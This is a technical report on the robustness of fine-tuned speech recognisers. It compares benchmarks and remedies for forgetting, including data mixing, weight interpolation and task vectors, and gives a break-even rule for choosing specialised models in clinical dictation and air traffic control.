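Developers can test a model with *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025), a ready-made grid released with its code. It covers 114 scenarios in English and a smaller selection in Spanish. Some use real recordings, including accented speech from Common Voice and conversations at meetings and dinner parties, recorded with microphones both close to the speakers and across the room. Most use altered copies of clean audiobooks and talks, with added noise, music, other voices, echo, filtering, or changes of speed and pitch. Others are adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm computes small disturbances to make a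 recogniser fail.

Most of the alterations have four levels of severity. For simulated rooms, the average reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels) rises from 0.27 to 1.33 seconds. The published settings include changes of sampling rate but no compression formats such as Opus. The Turkish grid includes Opus compression but no reverberation, so neither grid alone covers everything in step 5.

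The benchmark's basic measure of robustness is WER degradation, the model's WER in a scenario minus its WER on clean speech. Before averaging over scenarios, Shah and colleagues divide each scenario's degradation by an estimate of how badly the scenario damages the sound, so that errors on mildly damaged recordings count for more. The estimate combines the scores of two programs that predict how listeners would rate the audio, and these scores can disagree sharply. For the mildest rise in pitch, the two damage scores are about 34 and 86 on a scale whose average is 50. Small differences in the adjusted averages therefore deserve little weight.

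Speech Robust Bench revealed weaknesses that an average over public test sets had hidden. NVIDIA's Canary-1B led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but came fifth on the English part of the benchmark, while Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first. Canary was especially sensitive to echo, recorded room acoustics, and changes of speed and pitch. In Spanish, it handled most scenarios fairly well, but its word error rate was 205 points higher on accented speech than on clean audiobooks.

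Results by gender were less consistent. On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED-LIUM, Common Voice and AMI. Some of these sets have very few speakers; the TED-LIUM test set has only ten men and six women. A gap in one corpus may reflect a few individual voices, so a release test needs to include many speakers per group or find the same gap in several corpora.

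WER degradation can also mislead a developer who compares a fine-tuned model with its base, because it leaves out any loss that affects clean and degraded speech equally. Most of the loss on the Turkish grid was of that kind. Compression raised the base's WER by 0.56 points and the fine-tuned leaderboard entry's by only 0.18, which suggests that fine-tuning made the model more resistant to compression. Yet the fine-tuned model made many more errors than its base on the compressed recordings. A release test should therefore compare the two models' full WERs in every condition.

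### What simulated corruption can stand in for

Adding noise or echo to a recording doesn't change the speakers or the words, so a tester can use it to find which kind of corruption causes errors and the level at which the model starts to fail.

However, simulated noise is a poor substitute for real conversation. For each of the nine English recognisers in the benchmark's main results, the adjusted degradation was at least four times as large on real gatherings as on speech with added environmental noise. The comparison isn't like for like, because the benchmark measures degradation on gatherings against LibriSpeech, and the two differ in speakers, vocabulary and style as well as sound. Adding noise to audiobooks doesn't reproduce those differences. People at a dinner party interrupt each other, abandon sentences and change how they speak when the room is loud.

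A developer can use the benchmark's published code to make distorted copies of independent recordings of the intended users, then test the model on both the originals and the copies. The originals show whether fine-tuning has hurt recognition of these users' speech, and the copies show whether noise or echo makes the loss worse. Distortion doesn't add speakers or topics, so a few hours of new recordings will probably reveal more than another hundred ways of distorting the old ones.

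## What reduces the loss, and what does each remedy cost?

The best-supported remedy is to keep other kinds of speech in the training data. In a 2024 experiment, a recogniser trained only on children's speech had a word error rate (WER) of 22.4% on audiobooks, while one trained on both kinds of speech had a WER of 6.1% and did almost as well as the first on children's speech. If the original training recordings are unavailable, averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones can preserve much of the earlier accuracy, but usually loses some accuracy in the new domain. Training with simulated noise improves recognition in noise, but it did little for a Turkish model that had already become specialised. Most remedies don't make the finished model more expensive to run, but none is reliable enough for a developer to skip comparing the result with the base model.

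### Training on many domains

For *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training* (2018), Narayanan, Misra and colleagues trained one Google recogniser on 162,000 hours of English from six sources. YouTube supplied 117,000 hours, and the rest came from dictation, voice search, other searches, smart speakers and call centres. They compared this model with three narrower ones trained on parts of the same collection. The table gives WERs in per cent.

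| Test speech | Search and dictation model | Call-centre model | YouTube model | Six-source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5 | 98.6 | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| Dictation | 7.7 | 97.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Call centre | 25.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| YouTube | 54.9 | 97.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Telephone conversation | 31.4 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

The six-source model beat the narrower models everywhere except on YouTube, where it was 0.4 points behind the YouTube model. It also did best on telephone conversations, which none of the training sets included. These calls resembled the call-centre recordings acoustically, so they were a fairly mild test of unfamiliar speech.

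The call-centre model's WERs near 100% come largely from a difference in sampling rate. Its training recordings had 8,000 samples per second, and the recordings it failed on had 16,000. Converting the dictation test to the lower rate cut the model's WER from 97.8% to 24.1%. The sampling rate is worth checking before paying for new training data.

Broad training reduced the need for telephone data but did not remove it. A model trained from scratch on 700 hours of telephone speech had a WER of 13.5% on the calls, compared with 20.9% for the six-source model. After fine-tuning on 10 hours of telephone speech, the six-source model reached 13.2%, and with 100 hours it reached 11.3%. The search and dictation model reached only 16.3% with the same 10 hours. Fine-tuning also made the models worse on other speech. Narayanan and colleagues say that adding the telephone recordings to the full training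 mixture avoided this, but they published no figures for it.

Training took roughly a month on 32 GPU workers, since the model needed 15 to 20 passes through the collection and each pass took 1.8 days. The recogniser was of an older design with a separate language model. The team kept that language model the same throughout, so the results concern only the acoustic model.

Most developers now get the benefit of broad training by starting from a base model such as Whisper, then choose what to fine-tune it on. The Portuguese benchmark *CAMÕES* supports including more than one variety of a language. Models fine-tuned on either European or Brazilian Portuguese tended to do poorly on the other, while a single model trained on European, Brazilian, African and Asian Portuguese achieved state-of-the-art results across the varieties.

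Developers still choose the proportions largely by trial and error. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) treats the loss on a target domain as a function of the model's size, the amount of training data and the share of each domain in the mixture. With a reliable formula, a developer could compare mixtures before paying for a full training run. The experiments used text and images, so the formula would need testing on speech, where an hour of careful transcripts may help a model much more or less than an hour of rough subtitles.

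### Simulated noise and compression

The Google team's software placed each utterance in a simulated room with up to four noise sources, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) between 0 and 30 dB. It picked the settings at random from three million configurations, so the model almost never received the same distorted recording twice.

The team first tried this when training only on voice searches and dictation. WER on noisy dictation fell from 30.6% to 12.3%, a relative reduction of 60%, and on noisy voice searches from 17.7% to 12.3%. WER on clean speech hardly changed, going from 10.5% to 10.4% on voice searches and from 7.7% to 7.8% on dictation.

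With all six sources, noise training did make some results worse. It lowered WER on noisy dictation from 24.5% to 15.5%, but raised it from 7.6% to 8.4% on clean dictation, from 10.2% to 11.2% on clean voice searches and from 20.9% to 22.3% on telephone conversations. Narayanan and colleagues suspected the balance of the data. They had added noise only to the search, dictation and call-centre recordings, which were a small part of a mostly YouTube mixture, so the model received fewer clean and noisy examples of these than the smaller model had. They also thought it was harder to learn to cope with so many differences at once.

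Simulated compression followed the same pattern. In the smaller experiment, it lowered WER on heavily compressed MP3 audio from 13.6% to 10.6% and slightly improved results on uncompressed audio. In the six-source model, it lowered WER on MP3 audio by a similar amount but made results slightly worse in most other conditions.

The main added work is computing the distortions, which the Google system did on CPUs while the GPUs trained the model. The finished recogniser runs as fast as before. The clean-speech result from the smaller experiment may not hold for a broader mixture, so the test should still include clean recordings.

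Gündüz's noise-trained Turkish model is a less encouraging case. During training, each clip had a 45% chance of receiving added noise or simulated room echo. In noise, the model still did much worse than the unmodified base and barely better than the leaderboard entry it started from. Gündüz added these distortions after the model had already narrowed, so the result doesn't show whether using them from the start would have prevented the loss.

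### Keeping old data in the mixture

The direct remedy for speech missing from the training data is to add some of it. *SOA* (Shankar, Fan and Alwan, 2024) measured how much this helps a wav2vec 2.0 model on two domains, LibriSpeech audiobooks and MyST, which contains conversations between schoolchildren and a virtual tutor. The table gives WERs in per cent.

| Transcribed training speech | LibriSpeech clean | MyST (children) |
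|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 5.41 | 35.07 |
| MyST | 22.38 | 15.08 |
| Both | 6.08 | 15.57 |

Joint training did about half a point worse on children's speech than training on MyST alone, but it avoided almost all of the loss in accuracy on audiobooks. All three models appear to have started from the same pretrained network, which couldn't yet transcribe speech. The experiment therefore shows how to avoid producing a narrow recogniser, which is slightly different from keeping a finished one, such as Whisper, from becoming narrow.

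Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *AS-ASR*, took an already trained recogniser, the smallest English version of Whisper, and fine-tuned it on a mixture of TED talks and speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. WER on aphasic speech fell from 75.5% to 45.4%, while WER on TED-LIUM barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.6%.

Bao and colleagues kept the training set at 11,200 segments and varied the share of aphasic speech from 10% to 90%. As the share rose, the model got steadily better at recognising aphasic speech and worse at recognising the talks. They recommend a share of 50% or 70% as a compromise, but the right choice depends on who will use the recogniser.

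The unchanged TED-LIUM score is encouraging but limited evidence, because TED-LIUM also supplied training data. The model might have become worse at transcribing telephone calls or meetings, which the team did not test. The gain on aphasic speech is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had rewritten the patients' transcripts in standard English, so the model was partly learning to guess what a speaker meant. In the team's example, the desired output for a few fragments including "brown" and "water" is "I want a coffee". If GPT-4 also rewrote the test references, as seems likely, some of the improvement comes from the model adopting GPT-4's style.

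Data mixing requires transcribed recordings of every kind of speech on which the developer wants to preserve accuracy. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so nobody outside the company can replay the original mixture. Public corpora are an imperfect replacement. Including a little FLEURS speech in the training data did not preserve the accuracy of Gündüz's leaderboard entry on FLEURS readings, and adding Spanish readings did not preserve Voxtral-Mini's accuracy on impaired Spanish speech. Mixing also lengthens training, because the model spends part of it on old recordings instead of the new domain.

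### Adapting with text

A bank may have plenty of documents about its products but few transcribed calls. In a recogniser built around a large language model, developers can fine-tune the language model on text alone. But this trains the model on clean text, whereas in use it receives the much noisier output of the speech projector.

In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting a SLAM-ASR recogniser. They first trained it on 38 hours of speech about banking, insurance and healthcare, then froze the speech encoder and projector and used LoRA to adapt the language model to a larger banking collection.

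- In text-only adaptation, the model practised restoring banking transcripts that software had corrupted with random character errors. WER on banking speech fell from 8.0% to 6.38%.
- In paired adaptation, the ordinary method, it trained on banking audio with transcripts and reached 4.55%.
- In mixed adaptation, it trained on both and reached 4.19%. When only a tenth of the banking data included audio, about three and a half hours, it did about as well as paired adaptation with all 36 hours.

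Paired adaptation with audio for 20% of the banking data lowered WER on banking but raised it on the original mixture of banking, insurance and healthcare. Text-only and mixed adaptation also lowered WER on banking, with less harm to performance on the original mixture.

The text may not be the cause of this. In the text-only and mixed methods, half of every training batch came from the original domains, whereas the paired method used only banking data. Keeping old data in training protects a recogniser with or without extra text. Separating the two effects would have required a version trained on banking and original-domain audio, with no text-only examples. Mixed adaptation also wasn't always better in the new domain. On lectures about musical instruments, its WER with all the audio was 16.97%, compared with 15.97% for paired adaptation.

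Whisper's decoder takes encoded audio as input, so training it on text alone requires a substitute for the encoder's output. In *WhisTLE*, Pandey, Kumar and Tang (2025) trained a second network to predict that output from a transcript. They used its predictions to train the decoder on text from the new domain, then discarded the network, so the adapted recogniser is no slower or larger than before.

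Average WER fell from 11.9% to 8.8% across two sizes of Whisper and four small collections of new speech. Training on computer-generated speech made from the same text lowered it to 7.2%, and using both methods lowered it to 5.6%. However, the team had already fine-tuned the Whisper models that scored 11.9% on LibriSpeech or Common Voice. Some of the improvement might be recovery from that fine-tuning, and a comparison with unmodified Whisper would show how much.

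To prevent forgetting, Pandey and colleagues took two training steps on the earlier corpus for every text-only step, so their method needs old recordings as well as new text. They report gains in new domains but no WERs on the earlier corpus afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the extra steps prevented forgetting.

Adding an external language model during transcription requires no further training of the recogniser, but here it often increased errors. The simplest version, which adds the language model's scores to Whisper's, raised average WER by 13.2 points. Pandey and colleagues attribute this mainly to invented text. Whisper's decoder already favours likely word sequences, and the method did not correct for that. An external language model had helped Facebook's LibriSpeech model, but that was a CTC model with no such decoder.

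### Adapting with untranscribed audio

Shankar and colleagues also tested a method that needs recordings from the new domain but no transcripts. They continued wav2vec 2.0's pretraining on a mixture of audiobooks and children's speech, changing only the first few layers, which hold about 5 million of the model's 95 million weights. They then put these layers into the recogniser they had already fine-tuned on LibriSpeech.

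WER on audiobooks rose only slightly, from 5.41% to 5.48%. But WER on children's speech fell only from 35.07% to 32.81%, compared with 15.57% for joint training with transcripts. WER also fell on CMU Kids, a separate collection of children reading aloud, from 35.35% to 32.50%.

The method worked better for noise. With 100 hours of noisy audiobooks, WER on noisy speech fell from 15.29% to 10.86%, again with almost no change on clean speech. The first layers process the raw signal, so they may correct for noise better than for the way children talk.

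### Interpolating between the old and new weights

LoRA alone is not a reliable remedy, as the Spanish experiments on impaired speech showed, but a developer can reduce the changes after training. WiSE-FT, a method from image recognition, mixes a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base:

θ(α) = αθ_fine-tuned + (1 − α)θ_base

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a particular weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.60 in the fine-tuned model, an α of 0.7 gives 0.54. For a weight matrix that LoRA changed from W to W + BA, the formula gives W + αBA, so interpolation shrinks the added part. The result is one model of the original size, so running it takes no extra computation, and making it takes only simple arithmetic.

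Interpolating between a fine-tuned model and its base, by averaging their weights, usually gives a model that works well because the two share a starting point. Averaging unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, because their calculations are organised differently. According to Gündüz, interpolation in image recognition has kept most of the base model's robustness along with the accuracy gained in the new domain.

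The most direct test in speech is in *Weight Averaging*, by Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), who trained a small recogniser on six English dialects from Common Voice, one after another, starting with US English. After each new dialect, they averaged the weights from before and after training, with α set to 1/2 for the second dialect, 1/3 for the third and so on, so that every dialect had equal influence on the final weights. A harder version used five languages, with a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each language. The table gives WERs in per cent after the last round of training.

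| Method | Dialects, average | US English after six dialects | Languages, average | US English after five languages | Russian (learned last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.25 | 19.4 | 34.73 | 59.4 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning with 2,000 stored utterances | 14.20 | 18.1 | 23.65 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 13.72 | 17.2 | 20.28 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
| Averaging plus distillation | 13.72 | 17.1 | 19.54 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
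| A separate model for each | 13.14 | 17.3 | 16.97 | 17.3 | 11.0 |

Averaging almost eliminated forgetting across dialects and greatly reduced it across languages. It worked better than mixing in a small store of old recordings, and because it needs none, developers can use it where privacy rules prevent them from keeping customers' speech. Adding distillation, the method that stopped Akeret's model from outputting text during silence, reduced forgetting slightly further across languages but made no difference to the dialect average.

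Averaging reduced accuracy in the newest language, Russian, where the WER rose from 11.0% to 15.5%. With α fixed at 1/2, the WER was 12.5% for Russian but rose to 28.1% for US English. The choice of α therefore determines how much accuracy is lost in the new domain.

The recogniser had only 46.8 million weights, and all the recordings came from Common Voice, so the study gives little evidence about a model of Whisper's size or about moving from read sentences to conversation.

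### Why averaging two narrowed models did not help

In the Turkish project, Gündüz averaged the leaderboard entry with the noise-trained model. On clean FLEURS readings, the averaged model's WER was between those of the two models and well above the base model's.

The models' history explains why. Let τ₁ be the weight changes that turned the base into the leaderboard entry, and τ₂ the further changes that turned the entry into the noise-trained model. Then:

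entry = θ_base + τ₁

noise-trained model = θ_base + τ₁ + τ₂

average = θ_base + τ₁ + ½τ₂

The average keeps all of τ₁, the change that made the model narrow, and halves only τ₂, the change from the later noise training. Interpolating the noise-trained model with the unmodified base would give θ_base + α(τ₁ + τ₂), which shrinks both changes. Gündüz reports no result for that combination on the grid of noisy and compressed recordings, so it is unknown how much of the loss it would have reversed.

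### Checkpoint averaging

A training program usually saves several versions of a model, called checkpoints, as it runs. Averaging their weights smooths out some of the random variation between training steps and often improves accuracy a little, with almost no extra compute. But every checkpoint has already moved away from the base model, so averaging them does not bring the model back towards it.

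Checkpoint averaging alone evidently can't prevent severe forgetting. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme averaged the ten best checkpoints after each round of training, including the rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, but WER on US English still rose from 17.3% to 59.4% as the model learned four more languages.

Gündüz cites better results for large models from a study of English speakers with dysarthria. Averaging checkpoints within one run lowered Whisper large-v3's WER from 15.0% to 13.9%, and averaging across runs lowered it to 13.2%. The smaller turbo version improved only from 20.8% to 20.3%. These figures are for the speech the models were specialising in, so they don't measure whether averaging preserved other abilities.

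### Task vectors

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base's is called a task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. Adding ατ to the base is the same as interpolation. The idea becomes more useful when a developer has several fine-tuned versions of the same base and wants one model with all their abilities:

θ = θ_base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

The vectors can conflict, for example when one fine-tune raises a weight and another lowers it. The TIES method discards the smallest changes, then combines only those that match the dominant direction for each weight. The DARE method drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

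In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector*, Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Whisper to translate Chinese speech into English, one for each of ten names such as "Goethe" and "Berlin Wall". Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the models' ability to transcribe Chinese. TIES, a model-merging method, restored much of it. The character error rate with TIES was lower than unmodified Whisper's for six of the ten names and higher for the other four, including "Berlin Wall", where it rose from 10.1% to 21.8%.

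Combining several names in one model worked less well as the number of names grew. All the speech was computer-generated, and it is unclear how the vectors were scaled. The paper's stated rule scales a single vector by 1, which would reproduce the fine-tuned model, yet the reported scores for the two differ. The study supports the idea that smaller changes to a model's weights can preserve its other skills, but it is weak evidence about real speech in new domains.

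Each vector still requires fine-tuning a model, despite the words "without fine-tuning" in the title. In their merging study, Carvalho and colleagues trained ten versions of Whisper, one for each European Portuguese corpus. They had to use a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ because higher rates made training unstable.

### The Turkish recovery recipe

Gündüz's recovery model combined several of these remedies. It was trained on 875.2 hours of speech, with much less podcast speech than the leaderboard entry used. The largest parts were 253.8 hours of computer-generated news, 197.4 hours of YouTube speech with captions uploaded by users, and 184.0 hours of YouTube speech transcribed by specialists. Gündüz removed FLEURS from the training data and checked for overlap with the test sentences.

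The base model was the full Whisper large-v3 (1.55 billion weights) rather than turbo (809 million). Training used LoRA on two consumer GPUs and stopped after eight hours, about a third of the way through the data. The final model is the average of three checkpoints from that run. Gündüz also trained a second model with half the learning rate and averaged it with the first. The table gives WERs in per cent.

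| Model | YouTube speech | Synthetic news | Synthetic medical speech | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified large-v3 | 20.28 | 6.32 | 4.68 | 8.26 |
| Best single checkpoint | 17.06 | 4.81 | 3.88 | 8.34 |
| Average of three checkpoints | 17.01 | 4.66 | 3.71 | 8.16 |
| Second run | 19.56 | 6.23 | 4.40 | 8.25 |
| Average across the two runs | 19.47 | 5.89 | 4.06 | 8.29 |

The final model clearly improved on the first three tests, all from sources that also supplied training data. On FLEURS, it did about the same as the base model (8.16% against 8.26%), with a 95% interval for the difference running from 0.20 points worse to 0.40 points better. This was still better than the earlier Turkish models, which had done worse than their base on FLEURS.

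The mixture, the base model, the LoRA settings and the method of choosing a checkpoint all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. Averaging probably contributed little, because the best single checkpoint was already within a tenth of a point of the base on FLEURS. The evidence for the recipe also comes from a single training run, and FLEURS was not a fully independent test of it.

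Interpolating the weights towards the base did not improve WER on the main selection set, the held-out YouTube speech. Gündüz tried α from 0.3 to 0.7, and WER on that set rose steadily as the weights moved closer to the base. At α = 0.7, WER on FLEURS was 8.32%, no better than without interpolation. But this was a poor test of the method. The YouTube set shares a source with the training data, so moving towards the base was likely to reduce accuracy there, and on FLEURS there was hardly any loss left to repair.

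The training took little compute, but the larger decoder needs more compute than turbo's for every transcription. The synthetic news, the largest part of the mixture, has a licence that forbids commercial use, so a company would have to replace it.

### Costs and evidence compared

The serving costs below are relative to the same base model without the remedy.

| Remedy | Data needed | Training cost | Serving cost | Strength of evidence |
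|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many domains | Thousands of transcribed hours from varied sources | Very high from scratch, but a ready-made base model avoids most of it | None | Strong for accuracy on varied speech, though new domains still benefit from their own data |
| Simulated noise and compression | Existing recordings and a library of noises | Low | None | Strong for noisy speech; clean speech sometimes gets worse |
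| Keeping old data in the mixture | Transcribed speech from each domain to be protected | Moderate, rising with the amount of old data | None | Good for domains in the mixture, weak for all others |
| Text-only or mixed adaptation | New text, old recordings and preferably a few hours of new audio | Low to moderate; Whisper needs an extra network during training | None | Good for gains in the new domain, weak for preventing losses |
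| Adaptation with untranscribed audio | New and old recordings without transcripts | Low | None | Moderate; one small model, with a modest gain on children's speech |
| Interpolation with the base | No old training data, but varied test speech for choosing α | Almost none after fine-tuning | None | Moderate; good results in a small recogniser, little evidence for Whisper |
| Checkpoint averaging | None beyond the fine-tuning data | Almost none | None | Weak as protection against forgetting |
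| Combining task vectors | A training set for each ability | One fine-tuning run per ability | None | Weak; the rare-word study used only synthetic speech |
| Turkish recovery recipe | 875 hours of mixed Turkish speech | Eight hours on two GPUs, plus preparing the data | None compared with large-v3, higher than turbo | Weak; one run, with several changes made together |

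## When is a specialised recogniser worth using?

A specialised recogniser is worth using when it prevents more errors in its own field than it adds on the other speech its users produce. In clinical dictation and air traffic control, recent specialised models usually beat general ones, often by a wide margin, but strong general models narrow the gap and occasionally win. Even a model that has got worse at other speech can make fewer errors overall. The Turkish leaderboard entry makes fewer errors than its base model until outside speech reaches 77% or 55% of the words, depending on how its decline on that speech is measured.

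### Clinical dictation

Google's MedASR is a small CTC model, with 105 million weights, for doctors who dictate their notes. Wu, Variani and colleagues (*MedASR*, 2026) pretrained it on audiobooks and fine-tuned it on about 4,500 hours of dictation from four specialties. They compared it with Whisper large-v3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model that accepts audio. The table gives word error rates (WERs) in per cent, with a small language model added to MedASR.

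| Test set | Whisper large-v3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 25.3 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Family medicine | 32.5 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Internal medicine | 44.5 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| General and internal medicine | 33.1 | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| EyeGaze (public) | 12.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The first four sets have new speakers but come from the collection that supplied MedASR's training data. On EyeGaze, the only set from another source, MedASR led Gemini by just 0.7 points, and without the language model it trailed by 0.1 points.

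MedASR's measured advantage depends as much on the model it is compared with as on the test. On radiology, MedASR leads Whisper by 20.7 points and Gemini by 5.4. Some of Whisper's errors may come from the length of the recordings, since Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time and a tenth of the internal medicine dictations last more than nine minutes.

MedASR did much worse when doctors were talking to patients. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) compared it with Whisper base.en, one of the smallest Whisper models. On Eka, a set of 543 clips of accented English full of drug names, MedASR had a WER of 17.9% and Whisper 23.0%. On PriMock57, the doctors' side of 57 mock consultations, MedASR had a WER of 42.8% and Whisper 19.1%. A larger Whisper model would probably have reduced MedASR's lead on Eka and increased its deficit on the consultations.

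Specialised models have less to gain in other clinical tests. On speech from breast cancer team meetings, *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) reports an average WER of 36% for Amazon Transcribe Medical, a commercial medical model, compared with 37% and 39% for two general models, Parakeet and Whisper large-v3. In *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on simulated German conversations between doctors and patients, and the best had WERs below 3% in some cases. A clinic that already has such a model can gain at most three percentage points on that kind of speech by specialising further.

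### Air traffic control

Controllers and pilots exchange short, formulaic messages over noisy radio, and general recognisers handle these badly. Piaget (2025), in *Improving ASR and Callsign Detection in Air Traffic Control Speech*, a student project at the Swiss university EPFL, tested Whisper medium on one hour of European recordings from the ATCO2 collection. Fine-tuning the model on 190 hours of air traffic control speech cut its WER from 44.6% to 17.8%. Fine-tuning can also help with far less data. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026), 1 hour and 12 minutes of real control speech was enough to cut the WER of Whisper small from 63.32% to 22.69%.

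But a model specialised in one airspace may not suit another. Chew, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, compared general and specialised models for a training simulator at the Republic of Singapore Air Force. These are some of their WERs, in per cent:

| Model | Specialised in | Mostly Western controllers (ATCOSIM) | General Singapore English | Singapore controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | nothing | 80.49 | 24.44 | 78.81 |
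| Parakeet | nothing | 53.22 | 21.90 | 63.12 |
| MERaLiON 2 | Singapore English | 48.63 | 19.48 | 73.95 |
| WhisperATC Large | air traffic control | 22.50 | 35.61 | 51.16 |
| WhisperATC Small | air traffic control | 54.33 | 18.68 | 40.93 |
| The team's fine-tuned Whisper | Singapore air traffic control | 21.67 | 21.17 | 19.08 |

WhisperATC Large made more than twice as many errors on Singapore controllers as on ATCOSIM, which it was trained on. It was also worse than unmodified Whisper on general Singapore English. WhisperATC Small, however, beat the unmodified Whisper small on all three sets.

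The team's own model did best on both kinds of air traffic control speech, though its training data included ATCOSIM and Singapore control recordings. The paper gives the model's word error rate on Singapore controllers as 26.08% in the text but 19.08% in the table. Both figures are far below the next best model's.

Some of these gains may come from formatting. Chew and colleagues measured a WER of 80.49% for unmodified Whisper on ATCOSIM but cite an earlier study that reported 16.74%. For WhisperATC, they measured 22.5%, compared with 1.19% in the earlier study. Differences in test clips or model versions could contribute, but the way numbers are written is an obvious possible cause. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert note in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* that general Whisper writes digits, whereas a version tuned for air traffic control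 spells numbers out, as the transcripts in this field do.

Piaget's comparison is more reliable on this point because the normaliser turned digits into words before scoring. The fine-tuned model still made 60% fewer errors than the unmodified one.

### Older Dutch speakers

The clearest case of a general model beating a specialised one is in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Leiden University Medical Center, recorded ten Dutch adults aged 65 or over talking to a health chatbot. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 6%, while a Whisper model of about the same size, fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers, had 14%.

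The test had only 11 minutes of speech, and the reference transcripts were large-v3's own output, corrected by one of the researchers. Using these transcripts favours large-v3, because any of its mistakes that the researcher missed would count as correct. Two other results suggest that this advantage doesn't explain the whole gap. The older Whisper large-v2, which was not used to make the references, also beat the specialised model, with a WER of 10%. On 200 Common Voice sentences read by older people, large-v3 had a WER of 3% and the specialised model 7%.

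### The break-even rule

Suppose that specialising lowers WER by g percentage points in the domain and raises it by l points outside. Let p be the share of words that come from outside the domain, and let a and b be the base model's WERs inside and outside it. The average WERs are then:

base = (1 − p)a + pb

specialised = (1 − p)(a − g) + p(b + l)

Subtracting the first from the second gives pl − (1 − p)g. The specialised model has the lower average when this is negative, which happens when

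p < g / (g + l)

The base model's WERs cancel out, so only the gain and the loss from specialising matter. WER is errors per word, so the share has to be a share of words. For example, a hundred one-word commands count for less than one dictation of more than a hundred words.

A specialised recogniser can be worth using even if it does worse outside its domain. On the Turkish leaderboard, the error rate of Gündüz's fine-tuned model was 3.15 points lower than its base model's on media speech and 0.95 points higher on the noisy private recordings. On a mix of the two, the fine-tuned model would have the lower error rate as long as less than 77% of the words (3.15 / 4.10) came from noisy recordings. If half did, it would average 10.92% and its base 12.02%.

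The same calculation works for any two models, even if neither is a fine-tuned version of the other:

| Specialised model and rival | Outside speech | Gain (g) | Loss (l) | Break-even outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish entry and its base | Noisy private set | 3.15 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Turkish entry and its base | FLEURS grid, 20 conditions | 3.15 | 2.56 | 55% |
| WhisperATC Large and Whisper large, on Singapore controllers | General Singapore English | 27.65 | 11.17 | 71% |
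| MedASR and Whisper base.en, on Eka | Consultations | 5.1 | 23.7 | 18% |

The two Turkish rows describe the same model and differ only in which recordings represent "other speech". A company with 65% outside speech would choose the fine-tuned model going by the first row and the base model going by the second. The grid's loss is also uncertain, and its 95% interval puts the threshold between 43% and 73%.

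A developer can weight each kind of outside speech by its share of the outside words, rather than choose one test set arbitrarily. If half of those words resembled the noisy set and half resembled the grid, l would be about 1.76 and the threshold 64%. If most of them resembled the board's private medical set, there would be no threshold, because the fine-tuned model did slightly better than its base on that set.

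### When some errors cost more

The rule treats every error as equally harmful. If an error costs c₁ in the domain and c₂ outside it, the condition becomes

p < c₁g / (c₁g + c₂l)

For the noisy Turkish set, doubling the weight of errors outside the domain lowers the threshold from 77% to 62%, while doubling the weight of errors inside it raises the threshold to 87%.

Errors on some words also matter more than errors on others in the same recording. Behling therefore calculated a second error rate that counts only medical terms, using a fixed list of 19,373 names of drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The scoring program treats a multi-word name as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as a complete miss, even though "insulin" is correct.

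On medical terms alone, MedASR's advantage on Eka grows to 12.2 points (18.6% against 30.8%), and its deficit on consultations almost disappears (24.5% against 23.4%). The two models break even on all errors when consultations supply 18% of all words, but on medical terms they break even only when consultations supply 92% of those terms. Because medical terms make up just 2.7% of the words in consultations and 11.6% in Eka, that is equivalent to consultations supplying about 98% of all words. A doctor who divides the day equally between dictation and consultations should therefore prefer Whisper base.en to minimise all errors and MedASR to minimise errors in drug names.

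The 1.1-point deficit on consultations is also smaller than the margin of error on either model's score, about 2.8 points. If there is no real deficit, MedASR is the better choice for medical terms whatever the share of consultations. But the list of terms leaves out bare numbers and was never meant to cover negation, so the score can miss a wrong dose or an omitted "no". A hospital would need to add numbers and negation to the measure before relying on it.

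Air traffic control has a similar problem with call signs, which identify aircraft. The lowest realistic WER in Piaget's experiments was 15.9%, yet the best realistic set-up recognised the whole call sign in only 42.4% of messages. A call sign can be six words long, and if each word independently has an 84% chance of being right, all six will be right only about 35% of the time. *ATCCaps* (2026) also found that the remaining errors of a Whisper model tuned for air traffic control were often in long call signs and place names. For a system that has to send an instruction to the right aircraft, g and l should measure call-sign accuracy.

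### A ceiling for the worst-served group

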